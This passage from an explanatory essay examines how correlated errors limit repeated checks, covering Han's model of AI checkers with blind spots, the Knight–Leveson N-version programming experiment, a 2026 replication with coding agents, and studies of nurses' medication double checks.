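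Going from five checks to ten divides the remaining errors by about 400 if the checks are independent, but only by 2.7 with the correlation. The decline is slower because the errors left after many checks are those that pass almost every time. An error that a check accepts half the time has about one chance in 1,000 of getting past ten checks, but one that a check accepts 95% of the time has a 60% chance.

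The share of errors left after *n* checks falls roughly as 1/*n*ᵇ, where *b* is larger if very few errors are close to undetectable. This polynomial decline is much slower than the exponential decline under the Odds Law. Here *b* is about 1.63, so once there are many checks, doubling their number divides the remaining errors by about three. Catching 99.8% of errors would take about 37 checks, compared with five under the Odds Law.

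The best number of checks may still be higher than the Odds Law implies if each check takes little effort and errors do serious harm. Correlated checks are less likely to catch each remaining error, but more errors remain for them to catch. In this example, the tenth check catches about 1.5 of the original 500 wrong answers, whereas a tenth independent check would find almost none.

A checker's blind spot limits how much any number of checks can help. Suppose the checker always accepts a tenth of the wrong answers. Of the 500 wrong answers, 50 will pass every check, so at best 500 of 550 accepted answers are right, or 91%. More generally, Han finds that checks from the same source can multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by at most one divided by the blind spot's share of errors, which is ten in this case. The blind spot corresponds to the shared term in the beta-factor model,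 which also remained however many pumps the plant installed. Votes among judges whose errors are correlated have a similar limit, usually expressed as an effective number of votes.

### When another check does harm

The calculations for the 70% checker assumed that it never rejects correct work. Suppose instead that it accepts each correct answer 80% of the time, and that a tenth of the wrong answers fall in its blind spot. Each check removes a fifth of the remaining correct answers but none of the blind-spot errors. After 20 checks, about 6 of the 500 correct answers and all 50 blind-spot errors remain.

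Han works through a less extreme case in which no error is completely undetectable. A check accepts 30% of wrong answers and 67% of correct ones on average, but the chance of acceptance varies from answer to answer within each group. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after 20, when about 8 of the original 1,000 answers remain. Under the Odds Law, almost every accepted answer would be right by this point.

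Another check helps only if the remaining correct answers are more likely to pass it than the remaining wrong ones. In Han's example, the fifth check accepts 75.0% of the remaining correct answers and 74.2% of the remaining wrong ones, so it helps very slightly. The sixth accepts 76.5% of the correct ones and 77.7% of the wrong ones, so it makes things worse. By then, the remaining errors are the ones the checker almost always accepts, while few correct answers are so plainly correct that it almost always accepts them too.

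Under the Odds Law, any check that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones raises the odds that an accepted answer is right. When the chances of acceptance vary from answer to answer, only the first check is guaranteed to do so.

### What Han assumes

Han's main assumption is that, for any given wrong answer, every check has the same chance α of accepting it and the verdicts are otherwise independent. This fits a developer who runs one checker ten times, or who uses several models with the same blind spots. It fits less well when a series combines one developer's model, another developer's model and a software test, because an error that one of these nearly always misses may be easy for another to catch. Such a series would need a separate α for each kind of check. When the correlation is high, Han recommends using a different kind of checker instead of running the same one again.

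Han tested the method on simulated data, with 4,000 cases in each experiment. In one experiment with a correlation of 0.3, Han used eight verdicts on each simulated error to estimate how α varied, and predicted that 95.4% of accepted answers would be right after five checks. In the simulation, 95.3% were right. Because the simulation followed the same assumptions as the theory, this result supports the way of estimating the correlation but gives no evidence of how strongly the errors of real AI checks are correlated.

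Measuring the correlation on a real system would take fairly little effort. A developer would collect wrong answers from the model that does the work, run the checker twice on each, and count how often it accepts the answer both times. The errors have to be ones the model made itself rather than planted ones.

Blind spots are much harder to measure. In Han's simulation, five verdicts per error could hardly distinguish errors that the checker accepted 97% of the time from errors that it always accepted, but 50 could. In theory, repeated checks have a ceiling of 91% if the checker always accepts these errors, and no ceiling if it accepts them 97% of the time. The difference matters less in practice, because an error accepted 97% of the time still has about an even chance of passing 23 checks.

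## The case that dependent checks still pay

A second check can be worth having even if it shares some of the first one's weaknesses, but the money might be better spent elsewhere, such as on improving the first attempt.

In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) accepted that separately written versions of a program share failures, and asked whether a company should pay for several ordinary versions or one very good one. He concluded that several versions running in parallel were significantly more reliable than even the best single programs of the time. He also thought they were cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

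*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software in the A320 and its successors, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

One reason to write a second version of a program is that improving the first brings diminishing returns. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures and miss those that cause rare ones. In a study of large IBM systems that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Testing is unlikely to reveal such a fault, but a second program may well handle the input that triggers it correctly. In an experiment with professional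 programmers, a second version prevented about 70% of the failures that the first would have had on its own.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the best-known study of shared failures, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program received up to 100 points from a radar and tested them against 15 conditions, such as whether some of them fit inside a circle of a given radius. It combined the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a program failed a run if any result differed from that of a carefully tested reference program.

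The students could use any textbook but could not discuss the work with one another. They tested their own programs, which then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs, which they considered equivalent to about 20 years of use.

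Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post about the experiment. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

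Programs from different universities failed on some of the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the students had to use a supplied function that ignored very small differences, so borderline cases could give different results. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but other students remembered only one of these cases.

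Knight and Leveson also asked the students which parts of the problem they found hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee's theory of varying difficulty would predict this similarity.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis, who had invented the method, and three of his former students thought the experiment had tested careless programming. They objected that the programmers were students, that nobody had imposed a development method and that 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. The figure was 27% in one of the critics' own experiments, though Knight and Leveson accepted that those inputs may have been harder. The 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, after the students had finished their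 own testing. Experience did not prevent shared failures. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as one by a student with no professional experience.

The critics also thought that a six-page specification gave the programmers too little room to differ. A later experiment at Avizienis's university used a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson replied that theirs was short because it described what the program should do but not how to do it. The longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike.

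In that later experiment, six teams' programs contained 82 faults before acceptance testing, and only one pair of faults was identical. The critics took this as evidence that a more disciplined process avoids the problem. But a vote fails when most of its versions fail on the same input, even if their faults look different, and the critics had not reported how often this happened. A NASA project with 20 programs from four universities did measure it, and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. One of the critics worked on that project.

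Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence, but their program may exaggerate how large the problem usually is. Bishop points out that the program is especially prone to error masking because it contains many steps of the form "true if any of these holds", and he thinks it could be close to a worst case. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program. They thought a system might still reach the required reliability by using more versions than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

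### How much the students' versions gained from a vote

Knight and Leveson's published counts also show how much protection a second version still gave. For a failure picked at random, another version picked at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been 0.05%. Shared failures were therefore more than 30 times as common as chance would produce, but the second version was still right about 98% of the time when the first was wrong.

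This average overstates how good the versions were, because half of all the failures came from a single bad program whose mistakes the others rarely shared. Dependence also varied greatly between pairs. If the Irvine program had been used to check the Virginia program with 323 failures, it would have been wrong in all 323 of those cases too.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used the same data to calculate how often a majority vote would have failed. On average, a single version failed on 698 inputs in a million and a vote among three failed on 37, 19 times fewer. Three independent versions with the same failure rates would have failed on about one. Shared failures removed most of the vote's theoretical benefit but left a large improvement. These figures are averages, however, and a company would be buying three particular versions. Some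 sets of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

Hatton had also argued that several versions help more as programmers get better. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst of the 27 versions one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The advantage of voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to as much as 92-fold. The NASA programs showed the opposite trend. Voting helped by factors of 12 and 64 in the two operating conditions where single versions failed most often, but by factors of only 2 to 5 in the other four, where single versions were much more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that we cannot trust the claim that several versions are always the better purchase.

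Where stopping is safe, two programs can guard against an error as long as they disagree when it occurs, whereas a vote among three programs needs two of them to be right. The control system for the Airbus A310's wing flaps runs two programs side by side and disconnects if their results differ too much. The crew can still land with backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red if two programs disagree.

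Bishop compares a vote among three versions with a pair that stops when its versions disagree, pessimistically assuming that all faulty versions share the same fault. If each version has a 50% chance of having no faults, the vote also has a 50% chance of being safe, so the extra versions add no safety. The pair has a 75% chance of being safe, because it fails only if both versions are faulty. If each version has a 90% chance of having no faults, the chance of being safe is 97% for the vote and 99% for the pair.

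Developers can also use disagreements between versions to find faults before release. When researchers reran an experiment with programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, comparing the versions' results exposed 31 of 33 distinct faults. In the launch programs, comparison found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more labour-intensive methods did.

### Making the methods different

Knight and Leveson's students worked separately, but they were not required to use different methods. Such a requirement could make the covariance negative in Littlewood and Miller's formula from *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*.

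Suppose half of the inputs are of one type and half of another. Programs written by method A fail on 1.9% of the first type and 0.1% of the second. Method B has the reverse pattern, so either method gives programs that fail on 1% of inputs overall. These opposite patterns make the covariance −0.000081, and adding it to the product of the two failure rates gives

P(two fail) = 0.01 × 0.01 − 0.000081 = 0.000019.

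The two versions fail together on about 1 input in 53,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Two versions written by method A would fail together on about 1 input in 5,500.

Bishop describes pairs of real faults in reactor programs that could never make both programs wrong at once. One program always gave a 1 when it erred, and the other always gave a 0. The first could therefore err only when the correct answer was 0, and the second only when it was 1.

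But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Measuring it requires many programs written by each method, and a company has only the few it will use. The covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in another experiment, though Littlewood and colleagues regard that case as rather contrived.

Using different methods can help even if the covariance is positive. If methods A and B are equally good, in the sense that two versions written with A fail together as often as two written with B, then a version from A and a version from B will fail together no more often than that. If one method is much worse, its extra failures can outweigh the benefit of using both. In a two-out-of-three vote, three versions written with different methods can also do worse than three written with the same method.

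### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Companies can now have AI models write extra versions of a program at very little cost, and can vary the model, the agent software around it and the programming language. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested whether this produces versions that fail on different inputs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026). They gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 combinations. The agents also received the 15 worked examples and the comparison function from the original experiment.

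Of the 69 combinations, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. Of the rest, 12 did not produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers. The 48 versions that passed then ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

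The agents' count of shared failures was 3.7 times what independence predicted, while the students' was about ten times. Despite the lower ratio, the agents' versions did not overlap less. An input counts once whether two versions fail on it or many do, and one very bad version with 10,469 failures accounts for most of the expected number. Among the Pascal versions alone, which excluded that one, there were 419 shared failures when fewer than 3 were expected.

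Most of the failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program should find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many versions calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle over 90 degrees. If one angle is over 90 degrees, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, these versions wrongly report that the points do not fit.

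Two other conditions depend on whether an angle differs from a straight line by more than a set amount. Ron and colleagues found the specification ambiguous about how to measure the angle. A program can measure the inside angle and compare it with slightly less than 180 degrees, or measure the outside angle and compare it with slightly more. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function treats two numbers as equal if they differ by only a small fraction of their size, so the methods can give different answers in very close cases. Versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in this way. Knight and Leveson's specification thus contained an ambiguity that could cause a shared fault, although they had believed that ambiguity caused none of the shared faults in their experiment.

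Changing the language or the agent system did not remove the overlap. In 146 pairs of versions in different languages, both versions failed at least once, and 81 of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs from different agent systems, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. Ron and colleagues conclude that changing the agent, model or language does not count as using a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense. They list shared training text among the possible causes of the overlap.

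The agent system Codex was an exception. None of its 11 admitted versions failed on any input, so any of them would have exposed every failure in the other systems' versions. They were useful as checkers because they had not made the circle mistake, whereas in many pairs of versions from different companies' systems, both had made it.

### Which failures the vote removed

Ron and colleagues also calculated how every possible group of three of the 48 versions would perform by majority vote, 17,296 groups in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. The share that never failed rose from 56% of single versions to 68% of groups.

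Voting eliminated almost all the failures of the one very bad version, because the other two versions outvoted it. It helped much less with the circle mistake. The votes that failed on any input failed on 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419, so nearly all of them failed on the same inputs. These numbers fit a group of 18 versions with the same failures. If we pick three of the 48 versions at random, the chance of getting at least two of those 18 is 31%, and 32% of the votes failed.

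Much of the improvement in the average therefore came from containing one outlier. The table compares the two experiments, with failures per million inputs:

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that never failed | 6 of 27 | 27 of 48 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures of a single version | 698 | 387 |
| The same without the worst version | 354 | 173 |
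| Average failures of a three-version vote | 37 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students did, but votes among the agents' programs failed more than three times as often. According to Bishop, no single fault appeared in more than 4 of the 27 student programs, so a second student rarely repeated the first one's mistake. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different reference programs and random inputs. Still, it suggests that the quality of individual versions is a poor predictor of how much a vote will add.

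Voting among more versions would have helped the agents. Since 27 of the 48 versions never failed, a majority vote among all 48 would have been right on every input. This would have worked only because fewer than half of the versions shared the circle mistake.

Ron and colleagues tested one specification and ran each combination once, so another task, or even another run, could give different numbers. They also tested votes between finished programs rather than having one agent review another's work. An agent that would have made the circle mistake itself might still notice it when reading the code next to the words "smallest circle". It might also accept a plausible but wrong formula, even though it would have written the correct one itself. The votes can't show which happens more often, because no agent saw another's program.

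## Do second checks by people catch medication errors?

Nurses check one another's work every day, and researchers have tried to measure the effect since at least 1992. Most of the early studies were too small or too crude to support firm conclusions.

### What the reviews found

*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reviews 16 articles on the subject. Nine asked health workers what they thought of double-checking, and only three were purely quantitative. The only randomised trial in a working hospital took place on three geriatric wards in Australia. Two wards had one nurse give out medicines for half the trial and two nurses for the other half, while the third used two nurses throughout. Over 46 weeks, the researchers counted 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two.

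This 29% fall was statistically significant, but its clinical benefit was unclear. The trial found that using one nurse instead of two would save 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses. On these figures, the second check took about 20 hours of nursing time for each error it prevented.

At a children's hospital in Glasgow, staff reported 195 errors in just over five years, and 130 of these had passed a double check. We can't work out a detection rate from these figures. If nurses double-checked most doses, most of the remaining errors would have passed a double check, no matter how many others the checks had caught. After the hospital's pharmacy began double-checking the drugs it dispensed, reported dispensing errors fell from 9.8 to about 6 a year. Alsulami and colleagues thought that numbers this small meant staff were leaving many errors unreported. They concluded that the evidence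 neither supported nor refuted double-checking.

Seven years later, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one recorded only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three explained whether and how they had distinguished independent from primed checks. The review again concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors.

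ISMP agreed that most of the studies were weak but objected to the conclusion. It counted both of the good studies that compared error rates as favouring double-checking. In one, Härkänen and colleagues watched nurses give 1,058 doses on four wards in Finland, and double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error. The other, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), tested double-checking in a simulation.

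ISMP also pointed out that all seven studies that compared errors found fewer with double-checking. Such a count is weak evidence when many of the studies are small or rely on staff to report their own errors. ISMP's better objection was that only two studies tested what it recommends, which is double-checking a few high-risk drugs. More than half looked at double checks for all kinds of medicines.

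### Two planted errors

Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to use a single check or a double check while treating a simulated adult with sepsis. The simulation included two planted errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. The table gives the share of pairs that caught each error, as ISMP reports it. The last column is an illustrative calculation, not a trial result.

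| Planted error | Single check | Double check | Expected from two nurses whose misses are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 79% |
| Wrong dose for weight | 9% | 33% | 17% |

Double-checking pairs caught both errors more often than they would have if the two nurses' misses were independent. This could be due to chance, because the trial was small: 7 of 21 pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 2 of 22 without double-checking. The instruction to double-check may also have made both nurses more careful. Even so, two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the wrong dose. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label but has to redo the calculation to spot a wrong dose.

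Some second nurses did harm by wrongly reassuring the first nurse, or hurrying her along, when she had doubts about a drug. In these cases, one nurse working alone might have caught the error.

A second nurse catches more errors when she knows what to look for. In a simulation at a Toronto hospital that Alsulami and colleagues describe, ten nurses acted as second checkers for chemotherapy pumps. With an old checklist, they caught 3 of 20 errors in which the pump was for the wrong patient. With a new one that had a specific item about the patient's identity, they caught 16 of 20. The item directed their attention to the patient's identity without priming them, because it didn't include the answer. The new checklist made no significant difference to how many pump programming errors they caught.

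### What nurses do on the wards

Westbrook and her colleagues studied how nurses check drugs at a children's hospital in Sydney. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded what each nurse gave and how the second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared it with the child's medical record, so the study did not depend on nurses noticing or reporting their own mistakes.

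The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses. Its policy explained at length why the nurses should not tell each other what to expect, and included a flow chart of their roles. Only 36 doses (1.0%) had an independent check, while 3,296 (92.5%) had a primed check and the remaining 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none.

Priming weakens a check in two ways. The first is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an expectation and overlook what does not. A nurse who has just heard "5 units" is more likely to read 50 as 5, and once the first detail looks right she may not look at the others. The second is that she may compare the syringe only with what she heard, and not with the doctor's order. If her colleague misread the order, drew up the wrong dose, and said that dose aloud, the syringe will match what the second nurse heard, and she will miss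 the error even if she reads every digit correctly.

Nurses have practical reasons for not checking independently. An independent checker has to start again from the order, often after leaving her own patient. Zhao and colleagues found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague all made nurses less likely to check as the rules required. Many also do not see the point of working separately. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential to a good double check, and three-quarters preferred to check together.

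In Sydney, required double checks made little visible difference. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses that were double-checked and 71 per 100 doses that weren't. The counts are high because any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules counted as an error, except giving a drug at the wrong time. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and conditions, the researchers calculated that the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check (an odds ratio of 0.89).

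The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so double-checking might have cut the odds of an error by about a third or raised them by about a fifth. The range is wide partly because only 231 doses went without a full double check. The study is good evidence that the hospital was not getting a large benefit from primed checks. It could not measure the benefit of independent checks because the nurses did so few.

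### When nurses chose to check

For another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines, the hospital let nurses decide whether to ask for a second check, and they asked for one on 416. The reviewer found 29 errors per 100 of those 416 doses and 37 per 100 of the rest. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Errors in the 416 doses were also potentially less serious.

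Independence can't explain this result, because only seven of the 416 checks were independent. A likelier explanation is that nurses who ask for a check usually have a reason, such as being unsure of a dose, so their colleague gets a real question and both of them think about it. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. Most of the difference was in dose errors, which fell from 29.0 to 17.3 per 100 doses.

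But nurses also chose to double-check more often in the evening and when they were not doing two things at once, and they may make fewer errors at such times anyway. The researchers adjusted for 13 such factors, but they could not adjust for how careful a nurse was. Careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes. The results could also understate the benefit of checks if nurses mainly asked for them on difficult doses, which would have had more errors to begin with.

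The difference between required and optional checks may also be due to chance, because the two odds ratios, 0.89 and 0.71, are only about one standard error apart.

Double checks took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. The researchers estimated that this came to about 133 nursing hours a day across the 340-bed hospital, at a cost of roughly A$2.7 million a year.

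### A trial of truly independent checks

Nurses on the wards hardly ever check independently, so Westbrook's team ran a simulation that required them to. The trial, published in March 2026, involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. They worked in pairs in 41 two-hour sessions, preparing and giving sets of medicines that contained planted errors. Every pair used single checks for some sets and independent double checks for others, so the researchers could compare the same nurses under both conditions. They randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines. In all, the nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 opportunities to detect an error.

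The table shows the share of errors they caught, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column gives the relative change after the researchers' statistical adjustments. Early-career nurses are those with less than five years of clinical experience.

| | Single check | Independent double check | Adjusted change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% (60.9 to 71.4) | 77.7% (72.9 to 81.9) | 11% higher (1 to 21 higher) |
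| Experienced nurses | 63.2% (56.5 to 69.4) | 82.5% (77.0 to 86.8) | 26% higher (11 to 44 higher) |
| Early-career nurses | 73.0% (63.6 to 80.7) | 67.0% (57.3 to 75.4) | 2% lower (14 lower to 11 higher) |

Independent double checks catch more errors than single checks, at least in a simulation with experienced nurses. For every 100 errors, a second nurse caught about 11 that would otherwise have got through, and 22 still got past both nurses. The double checks added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

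The experienced nurses gained so much partly because they caught fewer errors when working alone, 63% compared with 73% for their less experienced colleagues. If a hospital could raise every nurse's single check to 73%, it would get more than half of the improvement in detection that a second nurse brought overall. Westbrook's team similarly suggests that hospitals work on improving single checks.

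The result for early-career nurses is harder to explain. If the second nurse merely repeats the first nurse's misses, the detection rate should stay the same, yet the raw rate fell by six percentage points with double-checking. After adjustment, the difference was only 2%, which could easily be chance. The trial therefore does not establish that double-checking made these nurses worse at catching errors, but it gives strong reason to doubt that it helped them much.

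### Less effort when someone else will check

Westbrook's explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when other people share it. People mostly do this without realising. The first nurse relies on the second to catch anything she misses, and the second assumes that the first has already been careful. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021) argue in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* that when a second nurse catches an error, the first might not have made it if she had been working alone.

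The analogy with pumps fails here because a person, unlike a pump, may become less reliable when a backup is present. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports this effect in experiments where people verified automated decisions in a chemical plant, either alone or in teams of two. Each team member verified fewer decisions than someone working alone. In one experiment, the number of decisions verified by at least one team member did not differ significantly from the number verified by one person working alone.

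The 2026 trial measured loafing by comparing how many errors nurses caught when they checked alone with how many they caught as the first of two independent checkers. The main difference is that the first of two checkers knows someone will check after her. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when working alone.

Westbrook also reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect a planted error when working in pairs than when working alone. This figure must describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs' combined detection rate was higher than the single nurses' rate.

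Having two nurses check separately prevents priming but not loafing. A nurse who doesn't know her colleague's answer can't be primed by it, but she may still check less carefully because she knows someone else is checking too. Early-career nurses may be especially prone to this if they trust a senior colleague to catch what they miss. ISMP lists deference to authority, excessive trust in the other person and the belief that someone else will catch any mistake among the reasons double checks fail.

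### How far the nurses' misses overlapped

We can use the trial's raw rates to estimate roughly how dependent two nurses' checks are on each other. This estimate is an illustration, not a result of the trial, and it assumes that each nurse in a pair checks as well as a single nurse from the same group.

A nurse working alone missed 33.7% of errors. If two nurses' misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.337 × 0.337 = 11.4% of errors, and the pair would catch 88.6%. In fact, the pairs missed 22.3%. The conditional miss rate is therefore

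22.3 / 33.7 = 66.2%,

and the degree of dependence is

(66.2 − 33.7) / (100 − 33.7) = 49%.

This is almost exactly the level that THERP calls high. The second nurse provided about half of the extra protection that independence would have given. The same calculation for the two groups gives very different answers:

| | All nurses | Experienced | Early-career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors one nurse missed alone | 33.7% | 36.8% | 27.0% |
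| Errors a pair would miss if misses were unrelated | 11.4% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| Errors the pairs missed | 22.3% | 17.5% | 33.0% |
| Conditional miss rate | 66% | 48% | 122% |
| Degree of dependence | 49% | 17% | Over 100% |

Experienced nurses' checks were close to independent. If we vary only the pairs' detection rate across its confidence interval, the degree of dependence ranges from zero to 41% for experienced nurses and from 30% to 70% for all nurses.

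For early-career nurses, the calculation gives an impossible answer. One nurse alone missed 27% of errors, so a pair should miss no more than 27%, even if the second nurse missed everything the first one missed. These pairs missed 33%, which no degree of dependence can explain. Unless the gap is due to chance, it is wrong to assume that nurses check as well in pairs as they do alone.

Reduced effort can explain this result. If early-career nurses caught 26% more errors alone than as first checkers, they caught about 58% as first checkers and missed 42%. For the pair to miss 33%, the second nurse needed to catch only about a fifth of the errors the first nurse missed. A second nurse who catches so few must be either making much less effort or missing the same errors as the first. If both nurses had caught 58% of errors and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have missed only 18%.

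Loafing probably inflates the overall figure too. If every nurse's detection rate fell by a tenth in pairs, from 66.3% to 59.7%, the pairs' results would imply a degree of dependence of 25% instead of 49%. About half of the apparent overlap would then come from nurses trying less hard, and the rest from errors that both find difficult. Giving the second nurse a different method may help with errors that both nurses tend to overlook, but it won't make the first nurse more careful.

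These estimates come from planted errors, and nurses' misses may overlap more when the errors are their own. The simulation had about 55 opportunities to detect an error for every 100 doses, so the nurses would soon have learned to expect errors. On the wards, where dangerous errors are much rarer, both nurses may pay less attention. According to Westbrook, the nurses overwhelmingly reported that checks like these were not feasible on a busy ward.

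### Taking the second check away

Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan stopped requiring independent checks after at least four projects in five years to get nurses to follow its rules on them. Konwinski and colleagues report that one of these projects cut the number of drugs that needed a check. The nurses were pleased, but error rates hardly changed.

The hospital's software made the checks burdensome. When a nurse scanned one of the listed drugs, her computer locked until a second nurse signed. Finding a second nurse took 7.5 minutes on average, and anywhere from 2 to 32, while the patient waited for the drug. The hospital then let nurses in its 24-bed intensive care unit check most of these drugs alone, though they could still ask a colleague if they had a question.

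*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) compared the periods before and after a unit switched from double to single checks. Over 40 months, the unit gave 37,968 high-risk doses to 4,417 patients. The rate of reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly between the two periods. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.9 for a single check. The share of nurses who favoured single-checking rose from 59% to 94%.

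Over the full 40 months, there was no significant difference in the rate of errors with these drugs. The rate had fallen from 1.21% to 0.78% in the first year after the change, which looked like evidence that single-checking was safer. That fall may have been partly luck, especially as the project began after a serious review of an error on the unit, when rates may have been unusually high.

The study has two weaknesses. It counted only the errors that staff reported, and a nurse who works alone has no colleague there to notice and report an error. If single-checking let more errors through but staff noticed a smaller share of them, the reported rate could stay the same. The study was also too small to detect a change in the rarest and worst errors. If a life-threatening error reached a patient once in 10,000 high-risk doses, the unit would have had about four in the whole period, far too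 few to tell whether single-checking had doubled the rate.

*Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024), a commentary from Patient Safety Solutions, suggests that technology had already taken over much of the second nurse's job. Computers now probably do most of the dose calculations, and a barcode scanner confirms that the nurse has the right drug and patient. Removing the second nurse might have a different result in a hospital without these systems.

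But scanners miss some errors too. The commentary describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin for a patient who normally took 10. The nurse scanned the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer confirmed that everything was correct because the dose matched the doctor's order. She gave the injection, then reconsidered the dose, tested the patient's blood and treated him in time. A second nurse who only compared the syringe with the order would also have missed the error. To catch it, someone had to ask whether the order made sense for this patient.

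### Where Westbrook and ISMP disagree

Westbrook would let nurses decide when they need a second check, while ISMP would still require one for a few high-risk tasks. But both think that hospitals require far too many double checks and that primed checks are poor ones. ISMP calls double-checking a relatively weak safeguard and would rather hospitals redesigned a faulty process than added a double check to it. ISMP's Canadian sister organisation is a partner in Westbrook's new programme to replace double checks.

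ISMP and Westbrook disagree first about what a hospital should do while the evidence is poor. ISMP would keep an established safeguard because it sees too little evidence to abandon it. Westbrook doesn't think the evidence justifies the nursing time, which could go to watching for patients whose condition is getting worse. The 2026 trial partly supports both positions. Independent checks caught more errors, as ISMP expected, but the benefit was limited to experienced nurses.

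They also disagree about whether nurses can check independently on a real ward. ISMP thinks they can if the hospital asks for few enough checks. The Sydney study doesn't settle this, because its hospital required checks for 69% of doses, the kind of policy ISMP opposes. The Michigan hospital is a closer test because it had limited checks to higher-risk drugs. It then shortened the list, with no visible effect on errors. That counts against ISMP's view, but the evidence comes from only one hospital, and the account doesn't separate truly independent checks from the rest.

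The main difficulty for Westbrook's proposal is that nurses may not know when they need help. The optional checks in Sydney suggest that they often do, but a nurse who doesn't realize she has misread an order has no reason to ask for a check. A compulsory check could still catch her mistake, so ISMP's position is strongest for errors of this kind, provided that the second nurse goes back to the order herself.

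Westbrook took part in the 2019 review, the Sydney study and the 2026 trial, so much of the recent case against double checks comes from one research group. More evidence will come from her group's A$5 million programme, which will replace double checks with a stronger form of single-checking in ten Australian hospitals, according to Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids*. The university expects the programme to free more than 500,000 nursing hours a year.

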